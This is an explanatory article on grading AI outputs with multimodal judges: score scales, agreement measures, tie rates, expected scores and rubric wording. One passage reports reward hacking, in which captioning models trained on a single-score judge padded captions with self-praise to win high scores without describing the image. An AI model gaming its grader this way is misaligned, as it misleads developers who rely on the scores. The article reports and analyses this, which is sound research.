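# Grading open-ended outputs with a multimodal AI judge on several criteria

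## What a multimodal judge does and how its grades are checked

A multimodal judge is an AI model that grades another AI model's output and can take images, audio or video as input as well as text. Companies and researchers use these judges to grade image captions, answers to questions about charts, generated pictures and other work that a simple program cannot grade. They usually ask for one overall score, but two outputs of slightly different quality often get the same score, and it doesn't show what went wrong in either. They can instead give the judge a rubric, a written set of criteria such as factual accuracy or completeness, and ask for a separate grade on each.

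### One grading call

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two descriptions of a photograph of a dog and a kitten. The captioning model Qwen2-VL-72B, given an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail", wrote in part that the dog holds a stick in its mouth and the kitten stands on its hind legs and reaches for the stick. A person wrote that the kitten was leaping at the dog's face. Human annotators preferred the person's description because it got the kitten's posture right.

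To grade the Qwen caption automatically, a program sends the judge the instruction, the image, the caption and the rubric. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) includes a full prompt for grading captions with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text. The prompt begins with an instruction to act as an unbiased judge and examine the image attentively, followed by a description of each level on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 2 is for captions with "significant inaccuracies" or missing key elements, level 3 for captions that cover the main content but may include minor inaccuracies, and level 5 for captions that are highly accurate and comprehensively detailed. The caption comes next, between two markers that separate it from the rest of the prompt. The program sends the image through the model's image input. This template has no slot for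 the user's instruction, which hardly varies in captioning, but the same team's template for other visual tasks has one.

The prompt ends by asking the judge to analyze how well the caption matches the image, then write a line with "Score:" and a whole number. The level descriptions allow either a 2 or a 3 for the kitten caption. One judge might note that both animals are there, call the wrong posture a minor inaccuracy, and give a 3. Another might call the error significant because the leap is the whole point of the picture, and give a 2.

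A program then has to extract the number carefully, since a written analysis can contain other digits, as in "Step 2". Kumar and colleagues' program looks for "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If that fails, it looks for the words "score" or "rating" with a digit nearby, and if that fails too, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply. It also records the probability that the model assigned to each of the five digits, which distinguishes a near-certain 3 from a 3 that was only slightly more likely than a 4.

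*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge M that takes a multimodal input x and a prompt p and returns a grade ŷ = M(x; p). The aim is for ŷ to be close to y, the grade a human annotator gave, so human grades are the standard by definition, even when they are faulty.

### Work with no answer key

A program can mark a multiple-choice test because someone has written down the right answers. Nobody can do that for a detailed caption, because many different captions of one photograph are good, and a caption can be entirely accurate and still be poor. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, one model described a mural as showing a woman, and another described a deity or spiritual figure in the style of traditional Asian art. The first description was correct, but the annotators preferred the second because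 it was far more informative. Annotators also disagreed with each other, usually because they had different views of which parts of the image deserved emphasis, not because either had made a mistake.

The older workaround was to count the words that the model's output shared with a reference text written by a person. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE common in captioning, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "a gray kitten is leaping at the dog's face". The caption "a small cat jumps toward the dog's muzzle" means nearly the same and shares three words with it. The caption "a gray kitten is sleeping at the dog's feet" is false and shares seven. Any measure of this kind will favor the false one.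 Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) also object in *RubiCap* that such measures reward similar wording rather than accurate description.

In tests, word-overlap measures agree poorly with human judgments. On short photo captions, *CLIPScore* (2021) reports a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.17 for BLEU-4 and 0.20 for ROUGE-L, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. Cheng and colleagues tested long captions, using more than 6,000 pairs on which people had voted for one caption or declared a tie. BLEU-4 matched the human vote on 47% of the pairs. METEOR, an overlap measure that also credits synonyms and shared word stems, matched it on 58%, no better than a rule that always prefers the longer caption, which reached 59%. The model GPT-4o, judging without any reference text, reached 63%, and a second human annotator matched the first on 68%.

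### Where model judges came from, and the formats they use

Using a language model as the grader became standard after 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method, though it cites earlier and concurrent uses. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, and its judges saw only text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to images, using 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets and human grades of the models' responses. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to audio and video.

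Zheng and colleagues distinguished two formats, both still in use. In pointwise scoring, which they call single answer grading, the judge sees one output and scores it on a fixed scale, as in the caption call above. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison is less demanding because the judge doesn't have to keep the meaning of each score consistent. But it takes more calls, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten candidates need ten pointwise calls but form 45 pairs. Because it sees two outputs at once, a pairwise judge can also favor whichever comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar text answers and then swapped their order, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They addressed this by running both orders and counting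 a win only when the same answer won both times.

People find pointwise scoring hard too. Cheng and colleagues first asked annotators to rate single captions from 1 to 5. Most captions covered the main content of the picture, the annotators could not settle on precise grades, and their scores did not agree well, so the researchers switched to comparing pairs of captions.

Whoever sets up the judge also chooses how many grades to ask for. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in terms from educational testing. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric, or checklist, breaks quality into yes/no items. For the kitten caption, an analytic rubric might return 2 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, and a checklist might ask whether the caption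 states that the kitten is in the air. The judge can give one grade or several whether it scores a single caption or compares two. For example, it can compare two captions on accuracy alone.

A prompt can name several qualities without having the judge grade each one separately. In their template for general visual tasks, Kumar and colleagues tell the judge to weigh relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity, then give a single integer, so the output doesn't show how the judge rated each quality. Zheng and colleagues combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one metric, which they listed as a limitation of their study, and suggested separating them in future work.

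### What the grades are for

The most visible use is in benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues' CapArena-Auto has GPT-4o compare a new model's captions of 600 images with those of three baseline models. Each win adds a point, each loss subtracts one, and testing a model costs about $4. *PoSh* (2025) reports that manually evaluating one detailed image description takes 18 minutes, against about two seconds for an automatic judge. Benchmarks of office work now use similar methods. In GDPval-AA v2.1, a panel of AI judges compares the files that models produce for 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The results become Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* uses both pass/fail checks of each deliverable against a rubric and pairwise comparisons on analytical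 quality and on presentation.

Judges also choose among samples. A developer can have a model write eight captions for one picture, have the judge grade them, and keep the best. Test sets for this use need full rankings. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) provides an image test set of 240 prompts, each with responses from eight models, and people ranked the responses to each prompt from best to worst.

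The highest-stakes use of a judge is in training, where it is called a reward model. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) call reward models essential for training vision-language models. In Huang and colleagues' method, the captioning model writes several captions of one image, a judge grades each, and training makes the captions that score above the group's average more likely. Their judge is text-only and checks each caption against yes/no criteria that another model wrote with access to the image.

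For comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained captioners on the grades of an image-reading judge that gave one score from 0 to 10 relative to a reference caption. The smaller captioners learned to fill their captions with self-praise, which earned high scores without describing the picture. After training, one of them won only 7.8% of comparisons against the same model before this training. Huang and colleagues blame vague overall judgments, which is plausible. But they describe the collapse only for this judge, and not for a second one that also gave a single 0–10 score but saw no reference caption, so the single score cannot be the whole explanation.

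These uses require different kinds of accuracy. To pick the best of eight captions, the judge only has to rank the best one first, so being too generous to all eight does no harm. A rule such as "publish anything that scores 4 or more" requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

### Measuring agreement with people

Exact agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and a person give the same grade. Agreement within one point also counts grades one point apart, such as 3 and 4, as a match, which makes it very easy to satisfy on a five-point scale. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on about 5,700 answers from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, where the human grades lean toward the top of the scale. Based on their counts, a program that always printed "4" would have reached 31% exact agreement and 76% agreement within one point. The three judges reached 32% to 34% exact agreement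 and 70% to 76% agreement within one point.

Correlation exposes a program that gives every output the same grade, because a constant cannot rise and fall with the human grades. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of grades follow a straight line, from 1 (exactly on a rising line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (exactly on a falling line). Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only order counts. Suppose people grade five captions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge with a 100-point scale gives them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is 0.89 because the jump from 40 to 100 takes the grades off a straight line.

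For pass/fail grades the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Luck can account for a lot. If two raters each pass 90% of outputs at random, without looking, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

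Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 captions.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Person fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The person and the judge agree on 40 + 35 captions, so observed agreement is 0.75. The person passes 55% and the judge 50%. If their grades were independent, both would pass a caption with probability 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 and both would fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. This means agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, which is much less impressive than "75% agreement" sounds.

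The same caution applies to pairwise results. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of text comparisons with ties included and 85% with ties left out. A random judge would agree 33% of the time with ties included and 50% without them, so part of the increase comes from the higher rate of chance agreement.

Correlation also fails to detect when a judge grades every output too high by the same amount. Suppose people grade four captions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly 1, and agreement within one point is 100%, but exact agreement is zero and kappa over the five grades is about −0.23. With a pass mark of 4, the judge would pass the third caption, which people would fail.

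An offset that regular is easy to subtract once someone has collected human grades to reveal it, but real errors are less regular. Of 14 task types, one of Kumar and colleagues' judges agreed best with human grades on chart questions, with a correlation of about 0.51. Even there, a range wide enough to contain the human grade 90% of the time covered, on average, about three of the four points between 1 and 5.

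## Why a single overall score often fails to separate close outputs

Suppose a program has eight captions of one picture and needs the best. The judge gives five a 4 and the other three a 3, so the program has to pick one of the five at random. The five are close outputs, meaning their differences in quality are small compared with the steps of the judge's scale or the noise in its scores. Overall scores separate close outputs badly because the scale has few steps, judges use only part of it, the same output can get different scores on different runs, and strengths on one criterion can cancel weaknesses on another.

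### Coarse scales

On a scale from 1 to 5 a judge has to round, so a caption worth 3.6 and one worth 4.4 both get a 4. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves on text answers. Each judge scored two answers separately and then compared them side by side. A pair counted as a conflict if the scores and the comparison disagreed, including when the scores were equal but the comparison picked a winner. With five-point scores, Llama-3.1-70B was in conflict on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%. With 100-point scores, these rates fell to 17.9% and 24.0%.

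Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) counted the ties in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They took 5,000 prompts from a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 text-only judges score each response separately. Each judge used both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, with a written description of every level. It scored each response ten times, with some randomness in its output.

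For Llama 70B on the 1–5 scale, the preferred response scored strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%. The difference between those figures is the tie rate, 42.5%. In the remaining 7.4% the order was reversed, with the rejected response scoring higher. The same subtraction gives these figures for three of the judges:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
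|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

All 12 judges tied less often on the finer scale but made more reversals. A lower tie rate is not an improvement in itself, because some ties become correct orderings and others become reversals. Moving Llama 70B to ten levels raised its correct orderings by 11.1 percentage points and its reversals by 4.3, so the extra levels added information. For InternLM2.5 20B the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, about what breaking the ties at random would give.

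There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The reference preferences came from GPT-4, not people, so some reversals may be GPT-4's mistakes, and some ties may be pairs that a person would also call equal. The 1–10 prompt printed in the paper also includes an instruction to write a whole number between 1 and 5, just before it describes ten levels. The judges often gave scores above 8, so they can't have followed that instruction consistently, but it may have affected some scores.

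Adding levels to the scale doesn't guarantee fewer ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested text judges on 9-point and 99-point scales in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs with 9 points and 24% with 99, but GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%. Presumably GPT-4o used a few scores repeatedly, as people do when they rate things out of 100 and mostly write 70, 75 or 80.

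### Scores that bunch near the top

A 1–10 scale separates close outputs poorly when the judge uses only a few of its levels. In Girrbach and colleagues' test, most scores fell between 7 and 9, so only about three levels were in regular use. Preferred responses often scored above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues' explanation is that most responses look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

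How closely scores bunch together depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four text judges grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem came with one solution by an expert and nine by AI models, five of which were wrong. Scores from the two GPT-OSS judges were spread across the scale, while scores from the two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, especially those from the larger one, Qwen3-235B. All four graded the same solutions with the same prompt, so the difference has to come from the judges. Half of the solutions were wrong, so many of the scores near 10 were undeserved.

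The bunching hurt the ranking less than one might expect. Given one correct and one wrong solution, Qwen3-235B scored the correct one higher 69% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues averaged 64 scores for each solution. Two solutions that both usually get a 10 can still differ in how often they get a 9, and an average over 64 runs reflects that difference, whereas a developer who runs the judge once would usually see two 10s.

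Some evidence suggests that scores also bunch together outside text. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), average ratings of Gemini's outputs mostly fell between 3.8 and 4.5 across text, audio, image and video tasks. But the human ratings fell in the same range as the judge's, so Gemini's outputs may just have been good. Another model, Phi-4, often scored near 2 on image tasks, so poor outputs could still get low scores. The averages also don't show how many individual outputs tied.

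Scores can bunch in the middle of a scale too. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built mobile apps, reports that close candidates in that range get the same whole-number score. Its designers dropped separate scores and have the judge rank all the candidates at once. They add an exact copy of the reference design to the candidates and discard any ranking that doesn't put the copy first.

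### Variation between runs

A judge that samples its output with some randomness can score the same response differently from one run to the next. The most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched their own most common score for a response 70–80% of the time. Prometheus-v2 7B and Llama 8B did so only 40–50% of the time.

Even a fairly steady judge will often get close outputs wrong. Suppose it gives caption A a 4 on 70% of runs and a 5 on the other 30%, and gives caption B a 4 on 80% and a 5 on 20%. On average A is slightly better, at 4.3 against 4.2. If the judge scores each caption once, there are three possible results:

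- The captions tie with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.
- A scores higher with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
- B scores higher with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

So a single pair of scores puts the better caption first less than a quarter of the time. A developer can remove the variation by always taking the judge's most likely score, but then both captions get a 4 every time. Averaging repeated scores works, but each caption needs about 150 runs before the gap of 0.1 is twice its standard error. Son and colleagues found that, on their ten-point scale, the average of eight runs was typically within half a point of the average of 64 runs. That is precise enough to tell a 4 from an 8, but it doesn't help much in telling a 4.2 from a 4.3.

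Small gaps can also reflect the judge more than the outputs. In *DiffSpot* (2026), three image-reading judges rated screenshots of real web pages and of code-rendered copies for realness from 1 to 5. Each judge saw one image at a time, without knowing whether it was an original or a copy. Average ratings for originals and copies differed by 0.4 points or less in every group of pages. On individual pages, the gap between one judge's ratings of the original and the copy was almost no help in predicting another judge's gap.

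### Tie rates on images

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B as a judge on pairs of edited images from which people had already chosen the better one. When the judge scored each image separately, its scores matched people's choice in 58.3% of pairs. It picked the same image as people in 83.7% of pairs when it saw both together, so its separate scores missed differences it could detect.

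The 58.3% doesn't show how many of the misses were ties. Li and colleagues measured ties in another test, where the same judge saw both pictures together and could declare a tie. It called a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had picked a winner. When the researchers removed the tie option, its accuracy on pairs with a clear winner rose from 54.9% to 83.9%, so the judge could detect a difference in many of the pairs it had called ties.

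Li and colleagues also repeated the separate scoring of the edited pictures five times to see whether the order in each pair stayed the same. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for no more than chance, was 0.58, so the order often changed between runs.

Some ties are correct, though. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three image-reading judges compared pairs of generated images and decided which expressed a value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. The majority of people called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while the majority of judges did so for only 5. In the 30 pairs where people picked an image, the judges picked the same one 22 times. The human standard is shaky, since any two annotators agreed only 54% of the time, but the gap between 30 and 5 is too large to dismiss. Qwen3-VL 8B, by contrast, declared ties where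 people picked a winner. A developer who breaks every tie could end up with confident rankings of images that people consider about the same.

### Getting more out of one score

The probabilities that Kumar and colleagues' program recorded for each digit hold more information than the printed score, which is usually just the most likely digit. A probability-weighted score, or expected score, uses all of them:

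expected score = sum over i of i × p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability that the judge gives to score i. Suppose a judge would print a 4 for both of these captions:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Caption B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

For caption A, the expected score is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.30. The judge's probability was split mostly between 4 and 5 for A and between 3 and 4 for B, which the printed score doesn't show. The expected score also needs only one call and doesn't change between runs if the prompt and the output stay the same, but the developer needs access to the model's probabilities.

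Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this on 2,985 pairs of text responses, counting each tie as half correct. Using expected scores instead of printed scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain, 3.7 of 4.0 points, came from ties. Its printed scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 72% of those, up from the 50% credited for ties. The judges scored without reasoning first, because writing out reasoning tends to narrow the distribution of scores, which leaves less information to recover from it.

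*TrustJudge* combined expected scores with a 100-point scale. This lowered the rate of conflicts between a judge's scores and its comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. The judges became more self-consistent, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

Girrbach and colleagues tested expected scores and two other ways to get a finer score from a text judge. In the first, they ask the judge whether the response is good, allow only "yes" or "no", and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Two responses that would both get a "yes" might then score 0.97 and 0.99. In the second, they train a small classifier, called a probe, on responses labeled good or bad and leave the judge unchanged. The probe takes as input the judge's activations, which are the values computed inside the network, just before the judge writes its rating. It can pick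 up information about quality that the judge's output probabilities don't reflect.

This table gives average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between printed scores at random. The probes in this table were trained on the same kind of preference data as in the tie test.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
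| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Expected scores did best for three of the five judges and failed badly for the other two. Prometheus, another model trained for judging, didn't follow the new prompts at all. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's drop to poorly calibrated probabilities. It may also have a simpler cause. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a judge about to write "10" first puts its probability on "1". A simple weighted sum would then place some of the best responses among the worst. Anyone who uses expected scores can check for this or use a scale that stops at 9.

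In this comparison, the prompt for printed scores made the judge write feedback before its number, while the prompts for the other methods allowed only a number or a single word. Some of the difference could come from the prompts and not from the use of probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided this problem by comparing printed and expected scores from the same prompt.

Girrbach and colleagues also had the judges score responses by 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the order of the scores with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini. This test is closer to picking the best of several samples. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 with printed scores to 0.45 with expected scores for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1. A probe on Qwen3 14B reached 0.46, compared with 0.40 for its printed scores. These gains are useful, but every correlation is below 0.5, so the finer scores still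 ordered the responses quite differently from GPT-5-Mini.

Better separation didn't make the scores more accurate. On sets of single responses with reference ratings, expected scores correlated with those ratings about as well as printed scores did (0.60 against 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.64 against 0.63 for Selene-1). The probability of "yes" did worse, at 0.53 and 0.52, because it was usually close to 0 or 1. It can rank two good responses correctly but indicates little about how good either one is.

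Developers can also train a judge to separate close outputs. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for generated and edited images, using about 4,000 pairs in which one image was preferred. Their judge scored each image eight times without seeing the other image in the pair. A score for the preferred image earned a reward if it exceeded the other image's average by more than a set margin, and a score for the other image earned a reward if it was far enough below the preferred image's average.

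An earlier version of the training had no fixed margin and gave more reward for every increase in the gap between scores, and the scores drifted toward the two ends of the scale. Scores like these separate good outputs from bad ones but can't separate good outputs from slightly better ones. With the fixed margin, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 58.2% on one set of image-editing pairs and from 65.8% to 67.9% on a set of generated images. This judge ends with a single score, but it first writes its own yes/no criteria for each image, so it isn't a pure case of overall scoring.

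### Strengths that cancel weaknesses

These remedies don't help when two outputs earn the same score for different reasons. The caption with the kitten in the wrong posture might deserve a 2 for accuracy and a 4 for completeness. Another caption might get the posture right but leave out half the scene, and deserve a 4 for accuracy and a 2 for completeness. A judge that weighs both qualities equally would give each caption a 3. On a 100-point scale, both would score near 50, and their expected scores could also be equal. If the captions are for blind users who need to know what is happening, the second is probably better, but the overall scores don't reflect that.

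Girrbach and colleagues prompt their judge for a single 1–5 score that covers prompt following, helpfulness, informativeness, honesty, hallucination avoidance, truthfulness and safety. A 3 is for a response that is generally helpful but has gaps in coverage, minor hallucinations or unclear truthfulness. A thorough answer with one invented detail and a truthful answer that skips part of the question could therefore both get a 3.

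Bai and colleagues describe a similar problem in image editing. Two edits can both carry out the instruction and get similarly high scores, even though one looks more realistic or blends better into the scene. People may clearly prefer one, but both scores depend mostly on success at the main instruction.

It is hard to say how many ties come from responses with opposite strengths, because Girrbach and colleagues did not separate these from ties caused by rounding or bunching. Finding out would require grading the tied responses on each quality separately.

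## How the criteria of a rubric are chosen and worded

To distinguish two captions with opposite strengths, a rubric needs a criterion for each strength. A designer can find those criteria by reading a batch of outputs and noting how they differ. Captions of the dog and the kitten might get the kitten's posture wrong, leave out the dog, spend three sentences on the lighting, or be dull. The designer then groups these notes into a few criteria that overlap as little as possible, defines each one, describes the levels of its scale, and tries the rubric on sample captions.

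### Five criteria for open-ended answers

Multi-Crit, a benchmark that tests multimodal judges one criterion at a time, uses five criteria for open-ended answers about images. The wording of each has three parts: a definition, positive indicators that the judge should reward, and negative indicators that it should penalize. In shortened form:

| Criterion | Definition | Reward | Penalize |
|---|---|---|---|
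| Completeness and coverage | Deals with everything the prompt asks for, including the relevant parts of the image | Covers all key parts in some depth | Misses a requirement or an important visual element |
| Visual grounding and details | Ties its statements to things visible in the image | Refers to specific objects, colors, positions or text | Uses vague language that would fit many images |
| Factuality / no hallucination | Adds nothing that the image or prompt doesn't support | Makes only supported claims | Invents visual content or gets general facts wrong |
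| Creativity and expressiveness | Shows style on open-ended tasks and expert depth on analytical ones | Vivid phrasing, or professional analysis | Flat, literal or shallow writing |
| Clarity and coherence | Presents ideas in a logical order and in fluent language | Easy to follow, perhaps with a short summary first | Disorganized, awkward or repetitive writing |

The negative indicators rule out readings that a definition leaves open. For example, "A lively scene with two animals" contains nothing false about the kitten photo, and a lenient judge could call it grounded because both animals are visible, but the line about vague language rules that out.

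Grounding and factuality capture different qualities, though they can look alike at first. In one of the benchmark's examples, the task is to narrate a comic panel to blind listeners without mentioning the white name labels on the picture. One answer recounts the dialogue and describes almost nothing visible. The other describes the characters' hair and clothes, but gets the shirt colors wrong and mentions the labels. Human annotators preferred the second answer on grounding and the first on factuality and completeness. In 67 of 299 pairs of open-ended answers, people preferred one answer for grounding and the other for factuality.

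The criteria aren't perfectly separate. A caption that never mentions the dog could lose on completeness, for leaving out an important element, and again on grounding, for mentioning fewer visible details. The creativity criterion also covers two qualities, style and expertise, and the judge has to decide which one applies.

Two criteria can also be too closely related if doing well on one tends to mean doing badly on the other. Multi-Crit has a separate set of five criteria for reasoning problems, including "reflection and exploration" and "conciseness and efficiency". In 69 of 126 pairs, people preferred one answer for exploration and the other for efficiency. This is expected, because considering several possibilities takes more words. If a program averages the two grades, an answer's loss on one cancels much of its gain on the other. The separate grades are still useful to a developer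 who knows which quality matters more.

Unlike pointwise scoring, Multi-Crit doesn't need descriptions of score levels, because its judge only has to pick which of two answers is better on one criterion.

### Two criteria for generated images

A shorter rubric can work when the judge sees different evidence for each criterion. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a judge for generated and edited images. *T2T-VICL* (2025), which uses this method, describes its two criteria, semantic consistency and perceptual quality. For semantic consistency, the judge checks whether the generated image follows the instruction, with the instruction and any input images in view. For perceptual quality, it sees only the generated image and checks whether the picture looks right in itself.

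Suppose a user asks for a red bicycle and gets a flawless picture of a blue one. The picture should score low on semantic consistency and high on perceptual quality, but a judge that has read the instruction might mark it down on both. Hiding the instruction prevents this more reliably than telling the judge to ignore it. A developer could similarly hide the image when grading Multi-Crit's clarity criterion, since a judge can grade most of it from the text alone.

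A developer can learn little about what went wrong from only two scores, since a sixth finger and a smeared background both lower perceptual quality. *VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same two scores but also has its model mark defects on a 16 × 16 grid laid over the image, with one label for visual artifacts and another for mismatches with the instruction. The developer can then see where the fault is without adding criteria.

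### Fixed criteria and checklists for one prompt

Multi-Crit's five criteria and VIEScore's two are fixed, meaning they are the same for every prompt. The designer writes them only once, and average clarity scores over a thousand captions are roughly comparable between captioning models. But a fixed criterion can't include details specific to one prompt. "Makes only supported claims" doesn't include the fact that the kitten in the photo is leaping, so a judge that misreads the photo will also misgrade the caption.

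A checklist written for a single photo can include the item "States that the kitten is in the air". The judge then only has to read the caption, because the person who wrote the item has already done the difficult work of looking at the picture and deciding what matters.

That takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, 229 of them with an image or PDF attached. Of the 820, 528 have their own rubric, with a median of six criteria. Each problem took about 11 hours, including the time spent writing and reviewing the problem and its answer.

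Checklist scores are also harder to compare across prompts, because 70% on an easy list can be worse than 50% on a demanding one. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing the best of eight captions for one picture, since all eight are scored on the same list.

Items in a checklist rarely matter equally. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write a rubric for each visual question and label every item as essential or additional. For a question about a chart, giving the correct value might be essential and mentioning the axis units additional. Their scoring prevents additional items from making up for a failed essential one.

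### Rules for wording a checklist item

The GIM guidelines for rubric writers pair bad items with good ones. Four of the rules, with examples adapted from the guidelines:

| Rule | Weak item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| Include the answer | Calculates the length of side AB | Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters |
| Be specific | Is formatted to be easy to read | Uses a bullet-point list |
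| Test one fact | Names Ares as the god of war and Zeus and Hera as his parents | One item for the god, another for the parents |
| Don't test a fact twice | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry killed Bob" | "Bob is the victim" and "Larry was the killer" |

The first rule matters most when the judge is weak, because without "12 meters" in the item, the judge has to solve the problem itself before it can grade a solution. In the last row, "Larry killed Bob" gives credit a second time for identifying the victim. The guidelines also call for items that a judge can check quickly and that will stay true in later years, and they suggest 5 to 20 items per problem.

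The rules can be hard to follow. One GIM problem asks for an explanation of the infinite monkey theorem at five levels, each in exactly 100 words. Its first criterion, "Explains the theorem to a child in exactly 100 words", tests both suitability for a child and length. A 101-word explanation that a child would understand fails the criterion as written, and so does a 100-word explanation full of jargon. The judge can give partial credit, but the score won't show which requirement the explanation failed.

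*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) uses an extra rule because answers in its benchmark may combine text, images, audio, video and documents. Each rubric item belongs to one output modality, and a judge must be able to decide whether the answer meets it from that part alone, without comparing the audio with the video, for example. For a request to learn crochet, the rubric has items for the video, such as showing how to move the yarn and hook, an item for the still images, and one for the audio, which must pronounce "crochet" as "kroh-SHAY".

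The guidelines also don't allow an item to depend on the user's input. "Identifies the breed of the dog" would require the judge to work out the breed from the user's photo, so the guidelines replace it with "Identifies the dog as an Australian Shepherd or Miniature American Shepherd". Where several answers are acceptable, the item lists them or gives examples so that the judge doesn't require a particular one. The guidelines also replace matters of taste with visible properties. Instead of "The image is visually appealing", an item might require readable labels and an uncluttered layout.

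The two sets of guidelines differ on how much a rubric should cover. In GIM, a rubric should let a reader reconstruct the whole ideal answer, while in the Modality Maturity Index it includes only what determines whether the answer is correct. The GIM approach suits problems with one right answer, but for a caption or a drawing it would penalize good work that differs from what the rubric's author had in mind.

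### Describing the score levels

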